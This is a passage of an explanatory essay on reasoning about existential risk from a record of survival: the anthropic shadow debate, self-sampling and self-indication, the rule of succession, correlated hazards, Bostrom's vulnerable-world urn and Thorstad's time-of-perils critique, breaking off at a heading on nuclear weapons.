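Thomas accepts the arithmetic behind the factor of 5.5, which is the ratio of a true chance of 1/2 to the 1/11 that survivors see. He objects to using it in reverse, by multiplying an observed frequency of 1/11 by 5.5 to estimate the true chance.

The difference is easier to see with 1,000 dangerous planets, where the chance of an eruption in some period is 1 in 2, and 1,000 calm ones, where it is 1 in 100. As before, people survive one eruption in ten.

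| | No eruption | Eruption, with survivors | Eruption, no survivors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous planets | 500 | 50 | 450 |
| Calm planets | 990 | 1 | 9 |

Someone who knows that she lives on a dangerous planet should expect a clean record, because 500 of the 550 dangerous planets with people have one. But someone who knows only that her record is clean should think her planet is probably calm, because 990 of the 1,490 planets with clean records are calm. Her clean record is therefore a reason to doubt that her planet is dangerous.

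Thomas calls the mistake a form of base-rate neglect, which means considering new evidence while forgetting how probable each hypothesis was beforehand. In his example, a patient tests negative for a disease, though fewer than 1 in 100 people with the disease would do so. A doctor who was 99.9 per cent sure of the disease before the test should still be about 90 per cent sure after it. Similarly, Jack's long survival should make him so confident that P is low that learning about a few eruptions only raises his estimate to f.

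### The fishing net and the centenarians

Much of the shadow's appeal comes from comparisons with ordinary selection effects. In one, Sarah fishes in a pond with a net that catches only fish longer than six inches, so she learns almost nothing about how many smaller fish there are. Jack could not have found a fatal eruption in his past, so he seems to be in the same position.

Thomas points out that Sarah knows two things: her net has large holes, and she caught only large fish. Given the holes, the catch is no further evidence about the pond, so she has learned something about it only if the holes themselves are evidence. They would be if she knew that somebody had designed the net to catch every fish in that particular pond, though people naturally assume that the holes are not evidence. The large holes would then be good evidence that the pond has no small fish, even though she still could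 not have caught one.

Survivorship bias works the same way. David looks for ten people aged 100 who follow a Mediterranean diet, and finds that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. He learns little about the diet from this, because he could have found ten such people even if it were bad for the heart. If he had chosen ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, their survival would be excellent evidence for the diet.

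Jack knows that he belongs to the nth generation and that no fatal eruption came before it. The second fact follows from the first, so it adds nothing, just as Sarah's catch adds nothing to what she knows about her net. But the first fact is evidence about how frequent fatal eruptions are, because if they were frequent, there would probably be no nth generation. Jack is like Sarah with the specially designed net in this respect.

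### From a coin to an Earthling

Jack's situation differs from a coin-tosser's in several ways, one of which might matter. Thomas tests these differences one at a time in a series of cases.

Jacob first tosses an ordinary coin many times, and the proportion of heads gives a good estimate of the coin's chance of landing heads.

Next, he adds a dog that sometimes barks when it sees heads, but in this case never does. The dog's silence corresponds to the absence of a fatal eruption. Its silence makes a small number of heads more probable, but Jacob has already counted the heads. If the dog stays quiet nine times in ten when it sees heads, its chance of staying quiet through two heads is 81 per cent whatever the coin's bias, so Jacob can ignore the dog when he estimates that bias.

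In the third case, Jill is a Martian of Jack's generation. She studies the history of eruptions on Earth from Mars, where nothing threatens life. Barking made no difference to how many people existed, whereas a fatal eruption on Earth would have prevented all later generations of Earthlings. In the most controversial step, Thomas argues that Jill should still estimate P as Jacob estimates the coin's bias.

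The last step of the argument moves from Jill's estimate to Jack's. Jill would exist whatever happened on Earth, but Jack's existence depends on what happened there. If the anthropic shadow affects anyone's estimate, it should make Jack's differ from Jill's.

But suppose Jack and Jill have shared everything they know about both planets. Both know how many eruptions there have been, and that an nth Earthling called Jack and an nth Martian called Jill exist. They differ only in that he knows "I am Jack" and she knows "I am Jill". That could affect their estimates only if being Jack instead of Jill were more probable on some values of P than on others. Whatever P is, their shared evidence leaves each of them two possibilities, being Jack or being Jill, and Thomas sees no reason to treat either as more probable. So Jack should reach the same estimate as Jill.

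One might reply that Jack did not need to look at any rocks to know that his ancestors survived, because otherwise he would not be there. Thomas answers that Jack knows this only because he knows he is from Earth. Before learning where he lived, he could have been Jill for all he knew.

Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, also denies that observers are a special case. He argues that the same reasoning applies to any set of things when nobody is sure how selection produced the sample.

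### The prisoner and the firing squad

Philosophers had already argued about a similar case, imagined by John Leslie, in which fifty expert marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. Leslie thought the prisoner should suspect them of missing on purpose, rather than decide that there is nothing to explain because he would not be alive to wonder about it if they had hit him. If each marksman had a one in ten chance of missing by accident, all fifty would miss only once in 10^50 executions.

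Elliott Sober, a philosopher of science, at first disagreed. He argued that the prisoner's survival cannot help him decide whether the marksmen meant to hit him, because survival is the only outcome he could observe. A bystander could have seen a dead body instead, and so may conclude that the marksmen missed on purpose.

Oddly, this implies that the prisoner and the bystander should disagree even after they have told each other everything they know. Sober later accepted that the prisoner can learn from his survival, because the prisoner was alive before the shots and might not have been afterwards. He still applied his objection to the argument that the laws of physics must have a designer because they permit life, since nobody was alive beforehand to wait for the outcome.

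Human survival includes cases of both kinds. People who were alive during the Cuban missile crisis waited for the outcome, as the prisoner did, but nobody living today was alive before Toba erupted. If Sober's distinction is right, the first kind of survival can be evidence and the second may not be. Thomas's argument about Jack and Jill covers both, because it depends only on what they now know, not on whether Jack was alive before the eruptions.

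### What this does to earlier estimates

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues adjusted their upper limit on the extinction rate, μ, to account for the time humans may need to become scientists. In their fixed-period model, only the years after the first τ count as evidence, which gives a likelihood of e^(−μ(t − τ)).

Thomas objects that surviving those τ years is also evidence. Its probability is e^(−μτ), and multiplying the two gives

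e^(−μτ) × e^(−μ(t − τ)) = e^(−μt),

which is the original likelihood with no correction.

The other three models give the same result. The full evidence is that humans have survived for t years and that some are now scientists. Its probability is e^(−μt) multiplied by the chance that a species which lasts t years has produced scientists by then. Thomas follows Snyder-Beattie and colleagues in assuming that this chance does not depend on μ, so it reduces the likelihood of every rate in the same proportion. The upper limit, which one lucky step had raised from 1 in 87,000 a year to about 1 in 52,000, returns to 1 in 87,000.

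The assumption could fail if the hazards that threaten a species also change how quickly it develops science. If frequent smaller disasters slow a species down, scientists would be rarer in dangerous worlds, and our existence would be even stronger evidence of a low rate. If disasters speed it up, the evidence would be weaker.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues said that human observers will necessarily see a long safe period in their past. Thomas replies that people learn this from geology and biology and could not have known it in advance. If those sciences show that humans needed 200,000 years to develop science, the existence of scientists shows that humans survived for 200,000 years.

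His correction also tightens the limit on vacuum decay. The plain calculation uses the full 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang and gives, at 95 per cent confidence, an average of at least 4.5 billion years between such events. Tegmark and Bostrom's limit was 2.5 billion years.

### When to match a belief to a known chance

People should usually match their confidence to a chance they know, a rule the philosopher David Lewis called the Principal Principle. If Jacob knows that a coin is fair, for example, he should be 50 per cent confident that it will land heads. Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, develops a version of the rule for unusual cases. The rule is difficult to apply when the event affects how many people exist, because Jacob's confidence then depends on whether he applies it before or after he learns who he is.

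Suppose a fair coin decides how many people there will be: ten if it lands heads, and a hundred if it lands tails. Jacob is one of them either way, but he has forgotten who he is and knows only that he is one of these people. If he applies the rule now, he will be 50 per cent confident of heads. He then learns that he is Jacob. Since he could have been any of the people who exist, the probability of this was 1 in 10 after heads and only 1 in 100 after tails. He should therefore now be 91 per cent confident of heads, even though he knows that the coin is fair.

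This reasoning follows the *self-sampling assumption*, which treats an observer as a random pick from all the observers who actually exist. Under the *self-indication assumption*, one's own existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Jacob would then favour tails by ten to one before learning his name, and return to 50 per cent after learning it.

Thomas thinks Jacob should apply the rule once he knows who he is, and not worry much about what he should have believed before. People rarely lack all knowledge of who, where and when they are, and Thomas doesn't want ordinary reasoning about coins to depend on such a strange situation. That is sensible, but a supporter of self-sampling can reject the premise without contradiction.

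Both assumptions have awkward consequences. Self-indication favours universes with many observers before we consider any astronomical evidence. Self-sampling leads to the doomsday argument, which holds that if trillions of people are still to be born, we were born surprisingly early, so humanity will probably end sooner than we would otherwise think. Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, defends a version that he says works under either assumption, and puts the risk of global catastrophe at about 0.2 per cent a year. Thomas believes his version of the Principal Principle defuses the argument.

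Jill's case depends on this dispute, because eruptions on Earth affect how many people there are. If she used self-sampling, she might estimate a higher P than someone who counted people in the same proportion. But Jack would make the same adjustment, as Lukas Finnveden pointed out in an online discussion of Thomas's paper, adding that both must count the same people as observers. So even someone who rejects Thomas's premise has no reason to think Jack should distrust his record more than Jill does.

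### Replies to Thomas

The best replies so far come from that discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. The blogger Scott Alexander asked how Thomas's view fits with the fact that most planets cannot support life, since people should not conclude from the Earth's suitability that most planets are suitable. The economist Philip Trammell agreed but replied that a long history of life is still evidence about the Earth itself. Ćirković can therefore be right that the Earth's past is a poor guide to the average planet, and people on Earth can still use it to estimate their own risk.

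That answer is less helpful when a hazard has the same rate everywhere, as vacuum decay might. If there are enough planets, some will have survivors even at a high rate. Finnveden showed that this can matter under self-sampling. Suppose there are two periods, and every planet faces the same risk of a catastrophe between them, either 50 per cent or 10 per cent, with each equally likely beforehand. How confident should someone in the second period be that the risk is 50 per cent?

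| Method | Confidence that the risk is 50% |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary evidence, as with a day without rain | 36% |
| Self-sampling, one planet | 36% |
| Self-sampling, two planets | 39% |
| Self-sampling, very many planets | 41% |
| Survival counts for nothing | 50% |

Trammell replied that the extra few points come from the doomsday argument. Self-sampling favours the dangerous hypothesis even before anyone has survived anything, because that hypothesis implies fewer people. With one planet, this effect disappears by the second period, since everyone then knows how many people there have been, but with several planets it only partly disappears. Survival still lowers the estimated risk. Finnveden accepted this explanation.

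The figure stays at 50 per cent only if there are very many planets and observers use a peculiar *reference class*, the group from which they treat themselves as a random pick. This class must contain only people in the second period. They would be certain to find themselves in that period whatever the risk was, so they could learn nothing about the risk from being there.

Toby Crisford reached much the same conclusion in an earlier forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*. He noted that Bostrom, who helped develop the idea of the shadow, had argued in *Anthropic Bias* that people should trust such conclusions only if they hold for a fairly wide range of reference classes. Jessica Taylor's post *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* similarly argues that the effect goes away under either self-sampling or self-indication.

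The choice of reference class remains unsettled. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) combines the two assumptions, so that an observer's existence favours crowded universes but the chance of being that observer counts against them. In its main example, Alice knows only that she was born in Wales and that she could otherwise have been born in the United States. If she first treats every split of the population between the two countries as equally probable, her confidence that Wales has more people should rise from 50 to 75 per cent, but she learns nothing directly about the total population.

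They argue that the choice of reference class does not affect the important conclusions, as long as the class is large enough for the question. A class containing only people in the second period seems too small for a question about how often people reach that period. If so, the strongest version of the shadow also fails their test.

Another reader, Will Howard, raised a more practical objection. In his example, a player draws balls from a jar, putting each one back, and dies if he draws a red one. After many rounds, he can draw again or accept a fixed 10 per cent risk of death. Every player who gets this far has seen no red balls, so if they all trust their record, they will all draw again, even those with dangerous jars. Howard thought a rule that leads to the same choice however dangerous the jar is must be irrational.

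He withdrew the objection after simulating the game. An example with different numbers shows why. Suppose 1,000 players have jars with 1 per cent red balls, and another 1,000 have jars with 20 per cent. About 818 players with safe jars and 12 with dangerous ones survive 20 rounds. If all 830 draw again, about 10 will die. If they all take the fixed risk instead, 83 will. Survivors who do not know which jar they have therefore do much better to trust their record, even though it misleads the 12 with dangerous jars.

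This result depends on how common safe jars were at the start. If nobody could make a jar with fewer than 20 per cent red balls, even a very long run of safe draws would only show that the player had been lucky. Likewise, Jack's record can persuade him that eruptions are rare only if he already thinks that is possible.

### The next eruption

Thomas and the supporters of the shadow disagree about how Jack should estimate P, but neither side thinks that his ancestors' survival has lowered P. If nine eruptions in ten are fatal, the chance that an eruption kills everyone before the next generation is about 8 per cent if P is 1/11, and 45 per cent if P is 1/2. In either case, the chance has been the same since before the first generation.

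The same is true of the surviving players. All 830 have seen 20 safe draws and have equally good reason to be optimistic, but 12 of them still have a one in five chance of dying if they draw again.

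## The view that each period is an independent chance

The players who survive twenty rounds of Howard's game face the next draw with the same jar they started with. On this view, each century is likewise a fresh draw for humanity, and earlier luck doesn't improve the odds. The view doesn't specify how large the risk is, so it can be held by someone who thinks extinction very unlikely or by someone who expects it soon.

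### A risk that everyone knows

Suppose everyone knows that the risk of extinction in each period is p. The chance of surviving n periods in a row is then (1 − p)^n, as with the yearly rate μ earlier. If p is 1 per cent, humanity has a 90 per cent chance of surviving ten periods and a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred.

After n periods have passed, the chance of surviving one more is

(1 − p)^(n + 1) / (1 − p)^n = 1 − p.

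The n cancels, so it makes no difference how many periods humanity has already survived. With the same 1 per cent risk:

| Periods already survived | Chance of surviving the next | Chance of surviving all hundred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 99% | 37% |
| 50 | 99% | 61% |
| 90 | 99% | 90% |
| 99 | 99% | 99% |

The last column rises only because fewer periods remain. The risk in each period stays the same, although a person watching the column rise could easily feel that the world is becoming safer.

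If each period carries an independent 1 per cent chance of disaster, a long run of safe periods does not change the chance in the next one. It is therefore a mistake to think that the run has lowered the risk ("we always come through") or raised it ("we are due for a disaster").

The pessimist's version is the *gambler's fallacy*, the belief that a run of one outcome makes the other more probable. After a fair coin has landed heads ten times, heads and tails are still equally probable on the next toss. A gambler may expect tails because eleven heads in a row happen only once in 2,048 attempts, but ten heads followed by a tail is exactly as rare, and those are the only two sequences still possible.

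The proportion of heads tends towards a half even without extra tails to offset the early surplus of heads, though the gambler may also think they are needed. If the next thousand tosses include 500 heads, the total is 510 out of 1,010, or 50.5 per cent. There are still ten more heads than tails, but ten is a small share of 1,010 tosses.

A disaster can be overdue if something builds up between one and the next, such as strain along a geological fault. Turchin's worry about an overdue climate catastrophe depends on such a build-up, which is why he compares the Earth to a stretched balloon. Nothing similar builds up between asteroid impacts. The claim that "we always come through" could also be right if people have become better at handling danger. But both claims then depend on a cause, and the length of the run is not enough to show that the cause exists.

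### When nobody knows the risk

Nobody knows p, so the record can change what people believe about it. The simplest calculation starts with a *uniform prior*, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

We can find the chance of surviving n periods without calculus by treating p, the chance of extinction in each period, as the position of a point dropped at random on a line from 0 to 1. For each period we drop another point at random, and humanity dies out in that period if the point lands below p, which happens with probability p. Humanity survives all n periods exactly when p is the lowest of the n + 1 points. Each point is equally likely to be the lowest, so the chance of survival is 1/(n + 1).

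By the same reasoning, the chance of surviving n + m periods is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of surviving m more periods after surviving n:

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

For one further period, the chance of survival is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so the risk is 1/(n + 2). Statisticians call this the *rule of succession*. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace applied it to the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow.

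After ten safe periods the rule puts the next risk at 1/12. It might seem that the next ten periods should then look the same as they would to someone who knew that p was 1/12, but they don't:

| Further periods | Chance of surviving them if p is unknown | Chance if p is known to be 1/12 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 92% | 92% |
| 10 | 52% | 42% |
| 100 | 10% | 0.02% |

The figure of 1/12 is an average over many possible risks, some much higher and some much lower. If the risk is really one in a thousand, humanity will probably survive the next hundred periods, and the possibility of a risk that low accounts for much of the 10 per cent chance of surviving them. Someone who knows that p is 1/12 has ruled out that possibility.

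The uniform prior is a strange starting point, though. It gives humanity an even chance of dying out in the first period, whether a period is a year or a millennium. The length of the period also changes later estimates, because a prior that is uniform over the risk per year is not uniform over the risk per millennium. Suppose a species has survived a thousand years and we want the chance that it dies out in the next thousand. If we treat each millennium as one period, the chance is 33 per cent. It rises to 48 per cent if we use centuries and 50 per cent if we use years.

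As the periods get shorter, the formula approaches Gott's rule, t/(t + s), where t is the time survived so far and s is the further time in question. In this derivation the hazard is constant and only the estimate of it falls with age, contrary to Caves's objection that the rule makes the hazard itself fall. Caves's example of an unstable atom is still a good counterexample, because physicists know the atom's average lifetime and have nothing to learn from its age.

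Humanity has survived for 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries, so the rule of succession puts the risk of extinction in the next century at 1 in 2,002. Toby Ord, a philosopher who helped to calculate the upper limit on natural risk, said in an interview with Pethokoukis, *Is humanity prepared to handle catastrophic threats?* (2020), that the natural risk per century has to be lower than something like one in 2,000. "Has to be" is a little strong, since a species that faced a risk of exactly 1 in 2,000 per century would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting 2,000 centuries.

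### Lowering the estimate without lowering the risk

Howard's game shows how an estimate of risk can fall while each player's actual risk stays the same. Half the players had jars with 1 per cent red balls and half had jars with 20 per cent, so the average risk at the start was 10.5 per cent for a player who did not know which kind she had. Among those who survived twenty rounds, the average was about 1.3 per cent, because nearly all of them had the safer jars.

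A survivor is therefore right to lower her estimate from 10.5 to 1.3 per cent, although her twenty safe draws did not remove any red balls.

Ord makes the same distinction about climate change in *The Precipice Revisited* (2024). He thinks the risk of a climate catastrophe severe enough to end humanity or its prospects is lower than he had believed when he estimated it in *The Precipice* (2020), for two reasons. First, people have reduced emissions below what they would otherwise have been, which made the world safer. Second, scientists have learned that the worst cases of warming had been less likely all along. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) used to estimate that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by between 1.5 and 4.5°C, with about a one in six chance of more. It now puts the likely range at 2.5 to 4°C.

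Whether someone who takes comfort from a safe record is complacent depends on this distinction. It may be sensible to worry less about a hazard after learning that it is rare. But the record reflects the risk under the conditions in which people survived, including any precautions they took. A family that has gone thirty years without a fire, with a working smoke alarm and regular wiring checks, has evidence that serious fires are rare in such a house. If the family throws out the alarm because of this record, it will face a different risk, for which the thirty years are much weaker evidence.

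### Two hazards at once

Humanity faces more than one hazard, and the total risk depends on whether they tend to strike together. Suppose two hazards each have a 10 per cent chance of striking in some period, and either would kill everyone. In a hundred such worlds, each hazard would strike in about ten.

If two hazards each strike ten of 100 worlds and never strike the same one, they destroy 20 worlds and 80 survive. If they are independent, the second hazard strikes one of the ten worlds the first has already hit, so they destroy 19 and 81 survive. If they always strike together, they destroy the same ten worlds and 90 survive.

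The pattern reverses for hazards that people could survive one at a time but not together:

| How the two hazards are related | Worlds left if either kills everyone | Worlds left if only both together do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never together | 80 | 100 |
| Independent | 81 | 99 |
| Always together | 90 | 90 |

When hazards share a cause, assuming they are independent tends to overstate the total danger if each is deadly by itself. For two such hazards, each with a 10 per cent chance of striking per period, the chance of surviving ten periods is about 12 per cent if they are independent and 35 per cent if they always strike together. If the hazards are deadly only in combination, assuming independence can make the danger in each period look ten times smaller than it is.

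In *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, a review of Ord's book, Maheshwari writes that a pandemic might not end humanity by itself, but that a pandemic along with failures to deal with other risks might cause a permanent collapse of civilisation. A medical commission on threats to health also stressed that the threats it had identified are interconnected, according to UA.NEWS's *AI and nuclear war could lead to the extinction of humanity* (2026). Nuclear war is a clear example, since smoke high in the atmosphere could block sunlight and cause mass starvation. People would then have to survive both the war and the famine it caused.

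Whether the risks are independent matters less when they are small and each is deadly by itself. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the risk over the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from artificial intelligence that does not share human goals, 1 in 30 from pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. Treating these as independent gives a combined risk of 13.2 per cent, while adding them gives 13.5 per cent. Even if the other catastrophes happened only alongside one caused by artificial intelligence, the combined risk would be 10 per cent, because artificial intelligence accounts for most of the total.

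Removing a small hazard therefore does little to improve humanity's overall chances of survival while the large ones remain. Thorstad considers ignoring this background risk a common mistake in calculations about existential risk.

### Any number of hazards

Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, apply the same multiplication to any number of hazards. They imagine a universe with many civilisations and ask what fraction of them survive their early threats and grow very large, perhaps by settling other planets. If there are N independent threats, and a fraction f₁ of civilisations survive the first, f₂ the second and so on, then the fraction that survive them all is

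f₁ × f₂ × … × f_N.

Nobody knows these fractions, so Gerig and colleagues give each one a uniform prior. Each fraction then averages one half, and the average chance of surviving all N threats is 2^(−N). This chance is 50 per cent for one threat, about 3 per cent for five and less than 0.1 per cent for ten.

The result depends on how someone lists the threats. Splitting "pandemics" into natural and engineered pandemics halves the calculated chance of survival, though nothing in the world has changed. Giving every threat an even prior is therefore less neutral than it looks.

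This model also assumes that surviving one threat is no evidence about the chance of surviving the others. A civilisation that has survived the first nine of ten threats still has only an even chance of surviving the tenth. If instead the same unknown fraction of civilisations survives each threat, the rule of succession applies, and the chance of surviving all ten is 1 in 11 rather than 1 in 1,024. After nine threats, the chance of surviving the tenth is 10 in 11. A record of survival is therefore reassuring about a new hazard only to the extent that the new hazard resembles the old ones.

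Gerig and colleagues then add a version of the doomsday argument. We live in a civilisation that has not yet grown very large. If most civilisations grew very large, most observers would live in a large one, so our position suggests that large civilisations are rare. The following figures assume that a large civilisation has a million times as many members as a small one.

| Number of threats | Chance of long survival before considering our position | Chance afterwards |
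| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 7% |
| 2 | 25% | 1% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.2% |

This is gloomy, but the traditional doomsday argument, which covers only our civilisation, is far gloomier. It would cut an even chance to about one in a million. Both versions rely on self-sampling. Under self-indication, the correction disappears and the chances return to those in the middle column. Gerig and colleagues say they disagree among themselves about self-indication.

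Gerig and colleagues also consider what happens if nobody knows how many threats there are, as no one before the 1930s could have imagined nuclear war. They assume that half of all civilisations survive each threat and that we expect about three threats, and they try two ways of spreading probability around that average. Before taking our position into account, both give about a 40 per cent chance of long survival (the paper prints about 80 per cent, twice what its formulas give). Afterwards, one gives about 2 per cent and the other, for large civilisations a billion times the size of small ones, about 4 in a million. The second result is lower mainly because it gives more probability to there being dozens of threats. Nobody has much evidence about that, so these figures are best treated as illustrations.

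### Whether people learn from surviving

The independent model is most obviously wrong if people learn to reduce the risk. Suppose the risk starts at 1 per cent per period and each period of experience cuts it by a tenth, to 0.9 per cent, then 0.81 per cent and so on. The risks from all future periods then add up to only 10 per cent, and humanity has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely, whereas with a constant risk of 1 per cent that chance is zero.

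Ord doubts that people learn well from rare disasters. In Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020), he says that humanity learns mostly by trial and error, which works only while people can "feel the sting of the last error". The memory may last a couple of election cycles or sometimes generations, which makes it hard to keep up defences against a once-in-a-century event. Extinction is the extreme case because nobody would be left to learn from it, so people would have to learn from smaller disasters and near misses.

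Covid was such an opportunity, and the results were mixed. Ord says that developing a vaccine had never taken less than ten years, yet several Covid vaccines were ready within one. That capacity should help in the next pandemic. But he calls British spending on defences against future pandemics disappointing and American spending worse. He also mentions a hypothesis that the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were once good at managing such crises, but lost the skill over decades of not needing it. If so, quiet decades can leave people more exposed to the next crisis.

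Dangers in different periods can also share a cause. Hostility between two great powers may last for decades, so dangerous years come in clusters. In 2024 Ord judged that the risk from nuclear war had risen, for connected reasons. Russia had invaded Ukraine, its relations with the United States were terrible, and a treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear weapons was due to expire with little prospect of a replacement. An estimate of the risk in such years will probably be too low if it is based on a record made mostly in calmer ones.

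### Bostrom's urn

In the simple model, every period draws from the same jar. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), suggests that invention is different because people cannot un-invent anything. He compares human creativity to pulling balls out of a giant urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

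Bostrom knows of no civilisation that has drawn a "black ball", his term for an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Some inventions have destroyed other peoples, as when European ships and weapons reached the Americas and Australia. He writes that "we have just been lucky" to avoid a black ball, and does not credit careful technology policy.

Bostrom's main illustration is an imagined history of nuclear weapons. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he could not have known that making a bomb would be difficult. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough. Secrecy would probably have failed, since other physicists would have made the same discovery,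 and governments could hardly have confiscated all the world's glass and batteries. Eventually, someone would have started destroying cities.

Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* is roughly that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, the claim is that if technology continues to develop, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless governments become much better at preventing crimes and solving global problems together. Devastation need not mean extinction, since killing 15 per cent of the world's population would count. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

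The claim that we have been "just lucky" goes further than the record supports. We would also see a long run without a black ball if the urn held very few or none, and by the rule of succession such a run favours those possibilities. But the rule assumes that later draws resemble earlier ones. Most inventions in history, such as ploughs and printing presses, gave their makers no means of destroying civilisation, however unlucky they were. If powerful technologies tend to come later, thousands of safe early draws may be weak evidence about later ones.

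The risk per century also depends on the speed of invention. Suppose one invention in 10,000 is a black ball. A society that makes ten important inventions a century has a 0.1 per cent chance of drawing one in that century. If it makes a thousand, the chance rises to 9.5 per cent, even though the risk per invention is the same.

Inventions can also make one another safer, which a simple urn model leaves out. Bostrom allows for this, saying that a period of vulnerability may end once people develop a protective technology. Ord's examples include better air filtration and genetic sequencing that can detect an unfamiliar virus in wastewater. A new virus would be less dangerous in a world that already had both.

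### A temporary time of perils

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. If the risk stayed the same every century, humanity would have about a 16 per cent chance of surviving ten centuries and less than a 3 per cent chance of surviving twenty. Yet he told Pethokoukis that he thinks humanity has about an even chance of lasting as long as it possibly can.

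The two estimates are consistent only if the risk per century falls. Together they imply that humanity has a five in six chance of surviving this century and, if it does, faces a total risk of 40 per cent over all later centuries. At a constant one in six per century, the total risk after this century would pass 40 per cent in less than three hundred years.

Ord does not claim much precision for these numbers. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a forum post, quotes his warning that they are meant to show the right order of magnitude. In his 2024 talk, he said that none of his estimates for the four main hazards had moved very far. He thought the risk had fallen for climate change and risen for nuclear war. For pandemics and artificial intelligence, he saw many changes but no clear direction.

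The idea that the danger is temporary goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan. He imagined that many civilisations discover how to destroy themselves before they are wise enough to handle that power. Some perish, while others learn to set limits and survive what he called the "time of perils".

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, examines what follows from this idea. If the risk is constant at r per century, humanity survives for an average of (1 − r)/r further centuries. That is 999 centuries at a risk of 0.1 per cent, but only four at 20 per cent. At the higher risk, preventing a catastrophe this century gains little, because another will probably come soon.

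On this view, if every century has equal value, cutting this century's risk by a tenth brings the same expected gain however dangerous the world is. At a risk of 20 per cent per century, the cut adds two percentage points to the chance of surviving this century. Survival secures this century and on average four more, so the gain is 2 per cent of five centuries, or a tenth of a century. At a risk of 2 per cent, the cut adds only 0.2 points, but survival secures an average of fifty centuries, so the gain is again a tenth of a century.

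It can be much larger if the danger is temporary. If the risk in each dangerous century is r, the chance of surviving N of them is (1 − r)^N. The table below uses a risk of 20 per cent per century during the dangerous period and 0.1 per cent per century afterwards.

| Length of the dangerous period | Chance of surviving it | Gain from cutting this century's risk by a tenth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 centuries | 64% | 16 centuries |
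| 5 centuries | 33% | 8.3 centuries |
| 10 centuries | 11% | 2.8 centuries |
| 20 centuries | 1% | 0.4 centuries |
| 50 centuries | 0.001% | 0.1 centuries |

A later version of Thorstad's paper, *High risk, low reward* (2023), explains the pattern with an example. A person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of this weekend, and a long life ahead if she survives the weekend, has a strong reason to reduce the risk. If the same daily risk lasts all year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does, so she might as well enjoy the time she has.

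People who think that the present risk is high and that reducing it would be enormously valuable must therefore assume that the danger will end soon. Thorstad considers three reasons to think it will.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad replies that they give few details about how this would happen or how much it would lower the risk. For example, Ord mentions greater unity, because a single country bears only part of the harm from a global catastrophe. But for a country with 5 per cent of the world's people, joining a united world would make existential risk at most about twenty times as important to its government, which is far too small an increase to produce the reduction in risk that the theory needs. The increase would be even smaller for India and China, which each have over 15 per cent.

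The second reason comes from an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. Under suitable conditions, the risk rises at first and then falls towards zero. Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments available. His main objection is that consumption drives the risk in Aschenbrenner's model, while most people who think the risk is high blame new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since equipment that deflects an asteroid away from the Earth could also steer one towards it. Even if humanity would do best to spend much more on safety, each country has a reason to let others pay.

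The last reason is that people may settle other planets. If two settlements each had an independent 10 per cent risk of destruction, there would be only a 1 per cent chance of losing both. The risks from asteroids and volcanoes are probably close to independent, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only about 1 in 10,000 per century. Thorstad thinks an engineered disease or a hostile artificial intelligence that killed everyone on Earth could probably reach a colony on Mars too. The risks might be independent if settlements were many light years apart, but that is thousands of years away.

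In 2022 Thorstad concluded that the time of perils hypothesis is "probably false". The more cautious 2023 version finds the three arguments inconclusive. Both versions leave aside the possibility that artificial intelligence will end the dangerous period by helping people control other risks.

The hypothesis could matter a great deal even if it is probably false. Suppose someone gives a 10 per cent chance to a dangerous period of two centuries followed by a risk of 0.1 per cent a century, and otherwise expects a constant risk of 20 per cent a century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth then gains about 1.7 centuries on average, 17 times as much as if the risk were certain to stay at 20 per cent. For this argument to defeat the case for reducing existential risk, Thorstad would need to show that the hypothesis is very improbable.

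Surviving the next hundred years would not help to settle whether the risk is permanent or temporary. If the risk over that period is 20 per cent, humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving it on either view. The two views differ only about what happens after the dangerous period is supposed to end.

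## Whether the record covers hazards our ancestors did not face

Russell (1912), in *The Problems of Philosophy*, describes a man who feeds a chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck. Each meal had given the chicken more reason to expect another. Russell used the example to show that repeated experience can create an expectation that turns out to be wrong.

Russell thought that repetition makes an outcome more probable, though never certain. But he added, in his chapter *On Induction*, that a probability depends on the data, and that further data can change it greatly. Someone who has seen only white swans may reasonably expect the next one to be white, but he should be less confident if he knows that colour varies within many species. Similarly, a farmer who is fattening a chicken feeds it just as reliably as one who keeps it as a pet, so a hundred meals favour neither explanation.

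Humanity's long record of survival does not cover recent inventions, so judging their dangers requires a shorter record or other evidence. Nuclear weapons are the best test case because they have existed long enough to have a record of their own.

### Eighty-one years without a nuclear attack

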